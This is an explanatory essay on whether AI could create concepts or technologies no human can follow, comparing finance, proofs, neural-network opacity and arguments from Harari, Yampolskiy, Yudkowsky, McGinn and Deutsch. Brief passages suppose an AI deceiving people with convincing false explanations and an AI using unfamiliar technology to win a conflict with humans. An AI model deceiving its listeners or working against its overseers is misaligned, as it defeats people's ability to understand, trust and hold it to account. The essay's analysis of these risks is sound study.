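# Can AI produce ideas and technologies that no human can follow? A comparison with finance, encryption and chip design

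## What it means for nobody to be able to follow something

Some writers expect more advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems to create concepts, devices and institutions that no human can understand. Others answer that hardly anyone understands finance, encryption or computer chips already, and that societies manage by relying on specialists. The two sides often mean different things by "understand", and they sometimes differ about who has to understand and what has to be understood.

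The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised this worry about finance on 7 May 2024, at a summit of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own (BIS, *In conversation with Yuval Noah Harari*, 2024). The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024) reports that he guessed perhaps one percent of the population really understands how the financial system works, and asked what happens if AI makes finance so complicated that nobody does, including presidents, prime ministers and central bankers. He answered that democracy would end, because voters could no longer hold anyone to account for economic decisions, which are a large part of politics.

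He has asked the question several times, and the versions differ in strength. In November 2023 he told The Guardian that AI might create financial devices that only AI could understand, far more complex than the collateralised debt obligations he blamed for the crisis of 2007–08. *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), an interview for the magazine of the International Monetary Fund, quotes him on devices that "no human being is capable of understanding, let alone regulating". He went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he imagined financial strategies, perhaps ten years away, that are "mathematically beyond the human capacity of the brain" (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). This claim is stronger because people might come to understand a merely complicated system after years of study, but no amount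 of study would be enough for one that is mathematically beyond the brain.

### Following, and three ways of failing to

A person who can use a bank card, explain a mortgage or price an option can claim in each case to understand finance, so the narrower verb "follow" is more useful here. To follow a process or a concept is to be able to say what its parts do, why they produce the result, and what would happen if one of them changed. A cyclist can use gears knowing only that a certain lever makes hills easier. To follow them, the cyclist must also be able to say that the lever moves the chain to a larger rear sprocket, that the wheel then turns less for each turn of the pedals, and that an even larger sprocket would make hills easier still but flat roads slower.

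Which parts of something a person has to know depends on what that person is trying to do. Zednik (2019) shows this in *Solving the Black Box Problem* with a bank's program for judging loan risk. A teller has to know what information goes in (income, date of birth, address) and what figure comes out. The engineer who maintains the program needs to know the variables in between.

Something is *not yet followed* if nobody has understood it so far, but nobody knows of anything that would prevent someone from understanding it. For example, three mechanics may have failed to trace a rattle in an old car, but a fourth may still find the loose bracket that causes it.

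The calculation behind tomorrow's weather forecast is *out of practical reach*, meaning that it is too long, too fast or too costly for any person or team to follow in the time that matters. Forecasters know the physics well, but they cannot follow the particular run of arithmetic that gave rain at noon instead of sunshine. A person could do any one of the sums on paper, but doing all of them would take far longer than a day. As *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) points out, a prediction has to arrive before the event.

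Something is *out of reach in principle* if no human could follow it, whatever time and tools they had. At Davos, Harari gave the example of a horse, which can see that it passes from one owner to another for a few shiny coins but will never grasp the idea of money. Everyday human examples are hard to find, because anyone who could describe one in any detail would probably have begun to follow it.

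At any given time, these three conditions can look exactly alike, since in each of them people try to follow something and fail. If somebody succeeds, that shows the thing could be followed in principle all along, but failure tells us much less, because the next attempt might work even after a hundred have failed. The strongest version of Harari's claim is therefore hard to support with evidence, though that doesn't make it false.

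His political worry requires a much weaker claim than the strongest version. Suppose a regulator would need twenty years of study to follow a new financial instrument, and the market in it collapses this week. The regulator could follow the instrument in principle, but not in time, and so is hardly better able than the horse to hold anyone to account.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers usually discuss this as opacity, and most start from two definitions by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the parts that matter for trusting its result. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could not know all of those elements, "given the nature of X".

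The plain definition makes opacity a relation between a process and a person. A spreadsheet may be opaque to a client but clear to the accountant who built it, until the accountant forgets how it works. What counts as relevant also depends on the person. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step as an essential part of a proof while another finds it too trivial to mention. The word "all" makes the definition very easy to meet, since ignorance of a single relevant element is enough. Nearly everything is opaque to nearly everyone in this sense, which is one reason to prefer San Pedro's view, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees.

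Humphreys's explanation of essential opacity suggests that it means being out of reach in practice rather than in principle. He says that the computations in most simulations run too quickly, and are too complicated, for any person or team to reproduce or understand "in practice". He also allows that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can now handle, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear, so this obstacle is not a permanent limit of the human mind. Zednik accordingly reads the impossibility as practical, a matter of limited time, money and computing power. Greif similarly holds, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, that opacity is essential to the extent that a person has no realistic means of overcoming real-world constraints. On this reading, anyone who wants to get from Humphreys's essential opacity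 to things that no human could ever follow needs a further argument.

Humphreys would have thought the practical kind mattered. When another philosopher remarked that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without computers, Humphreys called this sort of remark a "philosophical fantasy". Scientists have to decide what to believe within their own lifetimes and with the machines they have.

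A person can also know every step of a process without being able to follow it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The output would be a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone could recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Someone who had read the whole tape might still be unable to say why the water swirled. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. According to Greif, Beisbart instead defines opacity by how difficult it is for people to know and understand why a result comes about. This definition is closer to what following a process requires.

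"Nobody understands it" is ambiguous too, since it can mean that no individual does or that no group does. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, describes the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution for the new decimal system. Human "computers" did the arithmetic, and each had to understand only one step, while a leading mathematician could survey the whole. If five mathematicians had instead shared the supervision, each in charge of a fifth of the scheme, no individual would have understood all of it, but the five together could have explained it completely.

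Harari's one percent is a count of individuals. It could fall to zero through specialisation alone, if some people understood each part of a system but nobody understood the whole. It would be much stranger if no group could understand the whole system, however its members divided the work. Humphreys thought this was already true of the computations in simulations, and that the causes were "very different" from those at work when scientists divide a proof among themselves. But philosophers still dispute whether the opacity of AI is anything new.

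### Internals, reasoning and product

With AI, it also matters whether people are trying to follow the system's internals, its reasoning or its product. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes text one word or fragment of a word at a time. Its *internals* are the immense number of multiplications and additions that select each word or fragment. Its *reasoning* here means the text that many models write while working towards an answer. Its *product* is what it finally makes, such as an answer, a program, a proof or a design for a financial contract.

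Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. The model writes that 8,051 is 90 squared minus 7 squared, and that a difference of two squares equals the difference of the two numbers times their sum, so the answer is 83 and 97. Anyone can follow the answer by multiplying the two numbers, and anyone who remembers some school algebra can follow the reasoning. But neither the multiplication nor the written reasoning shows what the model computed internally. It may have done something like the algebra, or it may have reached 83 and 97 another way.

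A model whose inner workings are opaque may therefore still give intelligible predictions, as Greif notes. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, describe a mathematical version, in which an opaque network produces a proof and a separate, well-understood program verifies it. They also discuss an example of the reverse. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a program that worked through 1,834 basic cases in over a month of computing. Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program was doing at each stage, but the proof was too long for anyone to read and check step by step.

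The financial devices in Harari's question are things an AI would make, separate from the AI itself. A model that nobody understands might invent a device as simple as a savings account, and a program that its programmers understand completely could generate a contract with ten million clauses. So even if nobody understands how a model works, people may still be able to follow what it makes.

### How a neural network is trained

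The way the models are built leaves their internals obscure even to the people who build them. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is turned into numbers and passed through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the totals, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. At the start, the weights are random and the output is useless.

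Training is the repeated correction of those weights. The computer runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the desired one, as a single number called the loss. For a language model the example is usually a passage of text, and the desired output is the word that comes next. The computer then works out, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

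new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

A network with one weight shows the whole procedure. Its output is the weight w times the input, and an input of 2 should give 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², whose slope is 4(2w − 6). If w starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, the slope is −16 and w moves to 2.6. The next two corrections take it to 2.92 and 2.984, and it settles towards 3. Nobody programmed the computer to multiply by three, but anyone can see from the final weight that it has learned to do so.

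The final inspection fails for large models, which have billions of weights. People can still follow the correction rule, and Duede and Davey point out that students in a first class on machine learning often have to program it. The developers choose the general form of the network, the learning procedure and the examples. As Zednik explains, they do not typically choose the final values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. They can print out every weight, but the weights interact in ways that do not simply add up, and the patterns a network has learned to detect often do not correspond to particular weights. The printout is therefore rather like Weinberg's mountain of tape. Humphreys drew the line in the same place in his later work on machine learning, which Ratti (2026) examines in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based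 Science*. He held that people build the hardware, the software and the architecture, and the computer constructs the internal representations.

Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) says that neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. This practical limit leaves open how much researchers could work out afterwards, given months to study an unchanged model.

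Developers can miss something quite simple about how their network works. Ratti gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer with high accuracy by picking up non-medical information left in the images by mistake. A radiologist would understand this rule if told it in one sentence, but the developers may know the whole training procedure and have access to every weight without suspecting that their network has learned it.

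## The case that AI will produce things beyond every human mind

Some writers expect AI to produce things that no explanation, however long, would make clear to anybody. The rule that the cancer network had picked up was different, because a radiologist would need only one sentence to understand it. "We are simply not smart enough to understand certain concepts", writes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks it would probably be harder for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to explain some of its decisions to the smartest person alive than for us to explain quantum physics to a four-year-old raised by wolves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines an agent that wins with options that "we didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand"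 even if we glimpsed them beforehand. He describes it in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas.

The arguments for this view come from the philosophy of mind, mathematics and the history of technology. Even if they were all sound, they would not all prove the same thing.

### Limited minds

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. A monkey may understand things that a rat cannot, and people understand electrons, which are real even though monkeys presumably cannot understand them. According to McGinn, nothing in the idea of reality guarantees that human concepts can capture all of it.

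McGinn's own candidate for something humans cannot understand is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and asks how anyone could find that property. Through introspection, people can observe their experiences but not how those experiences depend on nerve cells. When they look at the brain, they find only objects and processes in space, which they can explain without mentioning consciousness. McGinn concludes that neither method can find the property, and that people may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity.

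The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, regards it as a truism that human minds have limits. The genetic endowment that lets a human embryo grow arms also prevents it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Chomsky elsewhere separates problems, which people could solve but have not, from mysteries, which they could never solve. He adds that a mystery is always a mystery for a particular organism, so a differently built intelligence might find ours easy. The physicist David Deutsch holds that progress in explanation is unbounded. Chomsky replies that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless", since there are infinitely many English sentences but none of them is Greek.

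If people are cognitively closed to something, they cannot understand it even in principle. Chomsky's argument makes it likely that such a limit exists, but it doesn't show where the limit lies, and people could still be capable of understanding everything a machine will ever build. Chomsky treats finding the limit as a task for future research.

The comparison with rats also leaves out much of what people do when they are stuck. A person can ask someone else what a prime number is, or write down 2, 3, 5 and 7 and come back to them the next day, while a rat in the maze can do neither. Over centuries, people have also invented notations and instruments to handle what they could not hold in their heads. Chomsky concedes part of this when he says that humans lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match them with instruments. So people may be able to understand things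 that an unaided brain cannot.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) raise a related objection to McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. They distinguish having a true theory from grasping it intuitively. Physicists describe a particle as being in two places at once and can use the equations to predict its behavior, although the idea may never feel natural to anyone. Similarly, even if people could only ever find the theory of consciousness baffling, they might still be able to have it. A physicist can therefore follow a theory that feels odd, though merely putting in numbers and reading off results doesn't count as following it.

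The objection works well against McGinn's descriptions of bewilderment, but less well against his argument about where concepts come from, which doesn't depend on how anyone feels. However, McGinn grants that mathematical concepts do not seem tied to either perception or introspection, so his reason for thinking us closed to the theory of consciousness gives no reason to think us closed to any piece of mathematics. It therefore lends little support to Harari's idea of strategies that are "mathematically beyond" the brain. McGinn also says that a large increase in general intelligence would not remove the closure he describes, and that our descendants would still be stumped however large their frontal lobes grew, so long as they formed concepts as we do. An AI would therefore need to form concepts differently, not just be much cleverer, to understand what we can't here. *La clausura cognitiva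 permanece abierta* (Arias Domínguez, 2019) reports that McGinn has acknowledged that the closure thesis expresses an intuition and is not properly an argument.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a comparison that avoids the problem with rats. According to *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009), Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) considers people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk and write, but they will never understand some truths that other people understand. Similarly, beings as far above us as we are above them might understand truths that we never will. Edward replies that the comparison explains why this idea is intuitive, but doesn't refute philosophers who think they have good reasons to reject it.

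Edward gives an example to show that a shared language would not close the gap. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign, and the players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and checkmate, but can never understand how the mate works, even with demonstrations on the board. In a shorter restatement, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward says the explanations are too long for the child to follow.

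If length is the trouble, writing the moves down might help. Say the losing side has three possible replies to each of the winner's first three moves. That makes 27 lines of play, so a child who worked through one a day would finish within a month and have a notebook showing what happens after every reply. Since the example is his, Edward can insist that this particular child couldn't understand the win even with the notebook. But nobody knows whether adults have a limit of that kind, or only one that more notes would raise. Nagel and Edward make it plausible that some things are beyond human understanding in principle. They give no evidence that any particular thing is, or that AI will produce such a thing.

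### Designs from a later century

Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. A modern chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game but easy to contain outside it, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

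Part of this case concerns only prediction. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So you cannot predict every move of a much better player. But a commentator who failed to predict a move may be able to explain it well after the game, so a move can be unpredictable without being beyond human understanding.

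Yudkowsky's stronger version concerns an agent that knows facts we do not. His example is an eleventh-century household that wants to be cooler in summer. The family would see the point of running river water over nearby surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would not recognise it as a solution. The companion LessWrong article *strong uncontainability* sets the same story in the tenth century and names some of the missing facts, including the relation between pressure and temperature and how electricity can drive a motor.

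With those facts, the machine is fairly easy to understand. A motor compresses a gas, which makes it hot. The gas gives up heat to the outside air and condenses into a liquid, which then passes through a narrow valve into a region of lower pressure, where it evaporates, becomes cold and takes heat from the room. A clever person from the year 950 would need a long course of lessons, probably with working models, but there is no reason to think the lessons would fail, since people then had the same kind of brain as people now. The LessWrong article makes this point to show how much an advantage in knowledge can do without any biological difference.

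So the householder doesn't yet understand the air conditioner but could be taught to. The definition of strong uncontainability allows for this, since it covers strategies we would not expect to work "without being told further background facts". The article leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, "as with a chimpanzee encountering an air conditioner". The chimpanzee comparison returns to the argument from limited minds, and the sketch of the air conditioner adds nothing to that argument.

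The example does give a good reason to expect surprises. People in the tenth century did not know which facts they were missing, and we should not assume we are the first generation to know them all. How much surprise to expect depends on how well we understand the subject. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, and people have often been surprised by what influenced them.

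It also matters how long people would need to learn how a new technology works. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to unknown technology in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, they answer the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. The air conditioner suggests why that limit is only partly reassuring, since it breaks no law of physics and would still have astonished everyone in the year 950. The chapter, "We'd Lose", is about a conflict between people and machines. The technology would only have to stay out of people's practical reach until the conflict was over, so the losers would be in the same position as the regulator whose market collapses this week.

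### Explanations too long to read

An explanation might be too long for people to follow. Yampolskiy argues for this by comparing explaining a decision to compressing a computer file. He says a useful explanation has to be shorter than the model that made the decision, and some files provably cannot be shortened without losing information.

The proof is a matter of counting. Any file is a string of bits, meaning zeros and ones, and there are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits. A compression scheme has to give each string a code of its own, or a computer could not recover the original. To save more than k bits, the code must have fewer than n − k bits, and the number of codes that short (counting the empty one) is

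1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

So fewer than a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all the strings can be shortened by more than k bits. (If savings of exactly k bits also count, the limit doubles to 2¹⁻ᵏ.) For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 1,023 codes of nine bits or fewer, so no scheme can shorten even one string in a thousand by more than ten bits.

Almost every possible string, then, has no description much shorter than itself. But a typical string looks like a long record of coin tosses and contains nothing to understand. A list of every winning lottery number for a century would be nearly impossible to compress, yet anybody can understand a lottery. Useful things are far from typical, because people and machines select them for what they do, and engineers tend to build them from repeated parts. An engineer can specify ten thousand identical rivets in a bridge by describing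 one rivet and giving a rule for placing them. The counting argument proves that incompressible things exist in huge numbers, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI's inventions will be among them.

A short description also doesn't guarantee that people can follow the thing described. A few lines of code can run for a year, and there may be nobody who can explain the result. Yampolskiy himself quotes a paper by José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague on the difference between how much information something contains and how hard it is to understand.

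He answers the point about useful things by arguing that an AI could restrict itself to decisions with short explanations, but would then sometimes have to pass over the best one. This is plausible, and it would give companies and armies a reason to accept decisions whose reasoning nobody had followed. Counting strings cannot show how often the best option is long and irregular.

Mathematical logic gives a better argument from length, because it concerns theorems, which are not random. The argument applies to any fixed, consistent system of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. For any limit that a computer can calculate from a theorem's length, such as a million times that length or ten raised to the power of that length, some theorem in the system has only proofs that are longer. If every theorem had a proof within such a limit, a computer could decide whether any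 statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to the limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every statement.

Logicians can write down an example, using a technique invented by Kurt Gödel for making a statement refer to itself:

*This statement has no proof in the system with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.*

If the statement had such a short proof, the system could verify that proof and thereby prove the statement false as well, which a consistent system cannot do. So the statement has no short proof, and it is true. The system can also prove it, if necessary by showing that each of the finitely many shorter candidates fails. That proof must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

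Yet the paragraph above gave the reason in a few lines, because it assumed that the system is consistent. Gödel had shown that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If logicians add consistency as a new axiom, a short proof can replace the enormous one. In 1936 Gödel announced a general result of this kind, now called his speed-up theorem. When mathematicians move to a suitably stronger system, some proofs become shorter by more than any amount that a computer could calculate in advance. A proof that is hopelessly long in one system may therefore need only a new idea to become short. But the stronger system will also have theorems with enormously long proofs, so no single new idea removes the problem.

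These results put some proofs out of practical reach, but every proof is finite, so a reader with unlimited time could get to the end (though, as with Weinberg's tape, reading it all might not be enough to follow it). In the most extreme cases, an AI could not write down the 10¹⁰⁰ symbols either. The comparison between people and machines depends on proofs of intermediate length, which a computer can produce but no person can read. At one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, a proof of 17 million lines would take about sixteen years to read. A team could divide up the reading, but it would then have to put the parts back together.

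### Accuracy against simplicity

Yampolskiy's main claims concern more than the length of explanations. He uses *unexplainability* to mean that no explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He uses *incomprehensibility* to mean that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He exempts simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, and is mainly concerned with a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted situations.

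Yampolskiy illustrates the first claim with a lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and all the weights, which would be little more than a copy of the network and would help nobody. The lender could instead mention only the one or two facts that counted most. But the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. He concludes that an explanation becomes less comprehensible as it becomes more accurate, and vice versa.

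The short explanation is accurate for some applicants and misleading for others. Suppose that the network in effect gives points, that an applicant needs 600, and that the 98 lesser facts can add at most 50 in total. An applicant who gets 500 points from income and existing debts must be refused, whatever the other facts are. "Your income is too low for your debts" is then the complete reason for the refusal, even though it leaves out nearly everything the network computed. If the applicant got 560 points from income and debts, the same sentence would be misleading, because the lesser facts could have tipped the decision either way. The distinction also applies to real networks, but they combine facts in more complicated ways than adding points, so it may be hard to tell which kind of case one is dealing with.

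Yampolskiy overlooks this difference. He first requires an explanation to keep all the information relevant to the decision, which is reasonable. But he then treats explanation as lossless compression, which would mean keeping the irrelevant information too. To follow a decision, a person only needs to know what would have changed it. His trade-off is real when a decision depends on thousands of small factors that no pattern unites, but he does not show that the decisions of advanced AI must be like that. He accepts that people are also unexplainable by his standard, pointing out that they cannot say how they recognise a face and often make up reasons for what they have already done.

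The loan example concerns a model's internals, but for the second claim Yampolskiy also considers how a system might justify its decisions. He says an explanation would ideally be a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. Such proofs can be too long to read through or too complex to understand. He adds that anyone could in principle convert a neural network into an enormous list of "if" statements, which people could read without understanding the network any better.

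Yampolskiy's appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem is weaker. According to the theorem, any consistent system of the kind described above has true statements that it cannot prove. Yampolskiy pairs decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But a program reaches each decision by a finite series of steps, so a record of the steps always exists, though it may be useless to a reader. He admits that the pairing need not preserve what the decisions are about.

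He also suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond people, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests are timed and rank individuals against one another, so a score does not measure what a thousand specialists could work out together in thirty years.

If the gap in ability were as wide as Yampolskiy expects, people would also have trouble judging the explanations they did receive. Adults tell small children that a stork brings babies, and the children are satisfied. An AI that knew its listeners well could likewise give each of them a simple, convincing and false explanation, and feeling that they understood it would not protect them from being deceived.

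Near the end of the paper, Yampolskiy compares people with simple computing machines that cannot recognise patterns which more powerful machines recognise easily. A person can keep about seven items in short-term memory, while a superintelligence might keep a trillion. It is logically impossible for the simple machines to succeed, however long they run. Yampolskiy says people would fail "in practice", even though in theory, given infinite time, they belong to the same class as the machines they could not understand.

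## The case that people can come to understand anything an AI can

The physicist David Deutsch builds the opposite case on Yampolskiy's concession about infinite time. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he denies that artificial scientists, mathematicians or philosophers will ever use "concepts or arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding". A commenter quotes the whole passage under *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), a blog post by a Swedish mathematician. Deutsch has defended the view in several interviews since, and his argument has roughly these steps:

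1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any physical object can, given the right program and enough time and memory.
2. A person with notes and time is universal in this sense.
3. Understanding is a kind of computation.
4. So people and AIs can differ only in speed, in memory and in what they have learned.
5. People can add speed and memory with tools, and they can learn.
6. So people can come to understand anything that an AI can.

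The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Deutsch's reply. If our brains lack only speed and memory, Deutsch says, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means some deeper inability, he is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

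The second half of this reply is weak. McGinn's electrons are not supernatural just because monkeys cannot understand them, and a theory that only some minds could grasp would still explain the world. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch agreed that no experiment could refute his view, but asked anyone who asserts a limit to explain why it exists. That is fair, but anyone who asserts that there are no limits should also explain why. Deutsch's explanation is the universality of computation.

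### Running a program by hand

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. It reads one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. Turing proved that a single such machine can do the work of any other if someone writes that machine's table on its tape. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, describes the Turing machine as more or less a modern computer with unlimited memory. Deutsch gives the washing machine as an everyday example. Fifty years ago its electronics could only run a washing machine, but manufacturers now find it cheaper to buy a general-purpose chip and program it.

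A person with a pencil can do the same work as the chip. Take these instructions:

1. Write two whole numbers side by side.
2. If the left number is odd, copy the right number onto a separate list.
3. Halve the left number, ignoring any remainder, and double the right number.
4. If the left number is now 0, add up the list and stop. Otherwise go back to instruction 2.

The left number starts at 13 and the right number at 21. Since 13 is odd, 21 goes on the list. The numbers become 6 and 42, and 6 is even, so 42 stays off the list. The next pairs are 3 and 84, then 1 and 168. Since 3 and 1 are odd, 84 and 168 go on the list. The left number then reaches 0, and the list adds up to 273.

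Deutsch extends universality from computers to the whole of physics. In a piece for the Oxford Martin School, he says that a program could in principle simulate everything that the laws of physics require objects to do, to any desired precision. He needs this extension to treat the brain as a computer, but not for an AI on ordinary chips, which is already a program. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch pointed to his head and told the psychologist Steven Pinker that "there ain't nothing here but computation". Pinker replied that a computer might simulate a brain perfectly and still feel nothing. But it isn't obvious that following an idea requires feeling.

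### Carrying out steps and understanding them

A ten-year-old who can halve, double and add could get 273 from those instructions without knowing that it is 13 times 21. To understand why they work, the child would have to see that 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, that the odd numbers on the left mark those three parts, and that the list therefore contains 1, 4 and 8 times 21. The child could then say what would happen if instruction 2 said "even" instead of "odd". Only 42 would go on the list, because 2 is the only one of 1, 2, 4 and 8 that is not part of the sum for 13.

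In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made the gap between doing and understanding famous with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rules direct, and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would find sensible. Searle concluded that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes might understand Chinese, but they agreed that the person does not. That agreement matters here because Deutsch's conclusion is about what people can understand.

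Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" (1981) supports the view that a system can understand something its operator does not. It describes a book with a page for each of Einstein's neurons, full of numbers that record how the neuron responds to others. By looking up and altering these numbers, a reader could put a question to the book and eventually work out what Einstein would have answered. If the question were about relativity, the reader might learn a good deal from the answer, as from a letter by Einstein, but would learn nothing about relativity from looking up and altering the numbers.

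So the second and third steps of Deutsch's argument don't directly lead to his conclusion. A person can carry out any computation, and understanding may be a computation, but carrying it out on paper doesn't make the person understand anything. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of their kindergarten self, who knew some arithmetic and could have learned the rules of logic as a game with symbols. That child could have done any computation but would have had no idea why anyone would do it.

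Deutsch can make a better version of this argument because he separates the brain's hardware from the program it runs. The person in Searle's room runs a Chinese speaker's program on paper, while someone who learns Chinese changes the program in their own head. If the brain is universal, it could run any program that fits in it, including the one that amounts to understanding an AI's strangest idea.

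In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a conversation with the writer Sam Harris (2016), Deutsch guessed that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge of how to learn a language, since it is not much smaller than ours. But he thought nobody could teach the chimpanzee that knowledge, and someone would have to install it through surgery on a tiny scale. If he is right, an animal can be unable to learn something from any lesson even though its brain could hold it. People might be in the same position with some of an AI's concepts.

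Deutsch believes that people, unlike chimpanzees, already have a program that can create explanations of any kind, and he calls them "universal explainers". This is a separate premise that Turing's proof does not support. In his book, Deutsch allows that there might be several levels of ability below the universal explainer, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are not.

The history of science supports his view, since brains that evolved on the African savannah have produced quantum theory. But a list of everything people have understood could not include concepts beyond them, so it would look equally impressive whether or not such concepts existed.

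Rees might reply that other minds could have special hardware for concepts that ours cannot form. Deutsch told Patel that such hardware would be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial part that sent the same signals would do the same job, so people could add one. Whether the resulting person would be "us" is debatable. A sympathetic review of the book on the website Fourmilab lists "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools that people might build to explain everything. On such a broad reading, Deutsch could be right even if nobody now alive could follow a certain idea with any amount of teaching or notebooks.

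### The arithmetic behind one word

Even if speed and memory are the only differences, they may be enormous. Suppose that a language model uses 100 billion weights to produce each word or fragment of a word. (The leading companies do not publish this number for their best models, but the times below rise and fall in proportion to it.) Each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition, or 200 billion sums in all. A person might do one every ten seconds, which is quick for multiplying three-digit decimals by hand:

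200,000,000,000 × 10 seconds = 2,000,000,000,000 seconds

That is about 63,000 years without a break, or 190,000 years at eight hours a day. Deutsch puts the age of our species at 200,000 years at most, so someone who started when the species first appeared and worked eight hours a day would only recently have finished the word.

If eight billion people could divide the model's calculations perfectly, they would need about four minutes for each word and three days for an answer of a thousand words. But they would actually be much slower, because they could not start on one layer of the network until they had the results of the one before. They would then have the model's answer without knowing why the model had given it.

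Harris objected that AIs thinking a million times faster than people would do 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch answered that they would first have done one year of thinking, and could share their ideas with us then. At that speed, however, the first year would be over in about 32 seconds. Deutsch expects slower machines to come first, and people to use the same technology to speed up their own brains. Harris asked what would happen if AI proved easier to build than brain implants, which Deutsch found rather implausible. But AI has so far advanced much faster than brain implants, and no implant yet improves people's understanding of mathematics.

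A better reason to think that people could keep up, on which Pinker and Deutsch agree, is that much knowledge depends on experiments. A drug trial may last for years however fast the AI thinks. Such delays would give people time to learn in medicine and much of physics. People would have less time in mathematics or the design of financial contracts, where a machine can do most of the work without waiting for experiments.

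The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes what a mind can do directly from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building another mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a mind might be superhuman because it is fast, consists of many cooperating minds, or thinks better. These minds would be good at different tasks, but each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach would be the same. If people can build such minds, they share some of that reach. But this does little to help people understand what the minds produce, because a person who builds a machine to solve a problem may not understand the solution.

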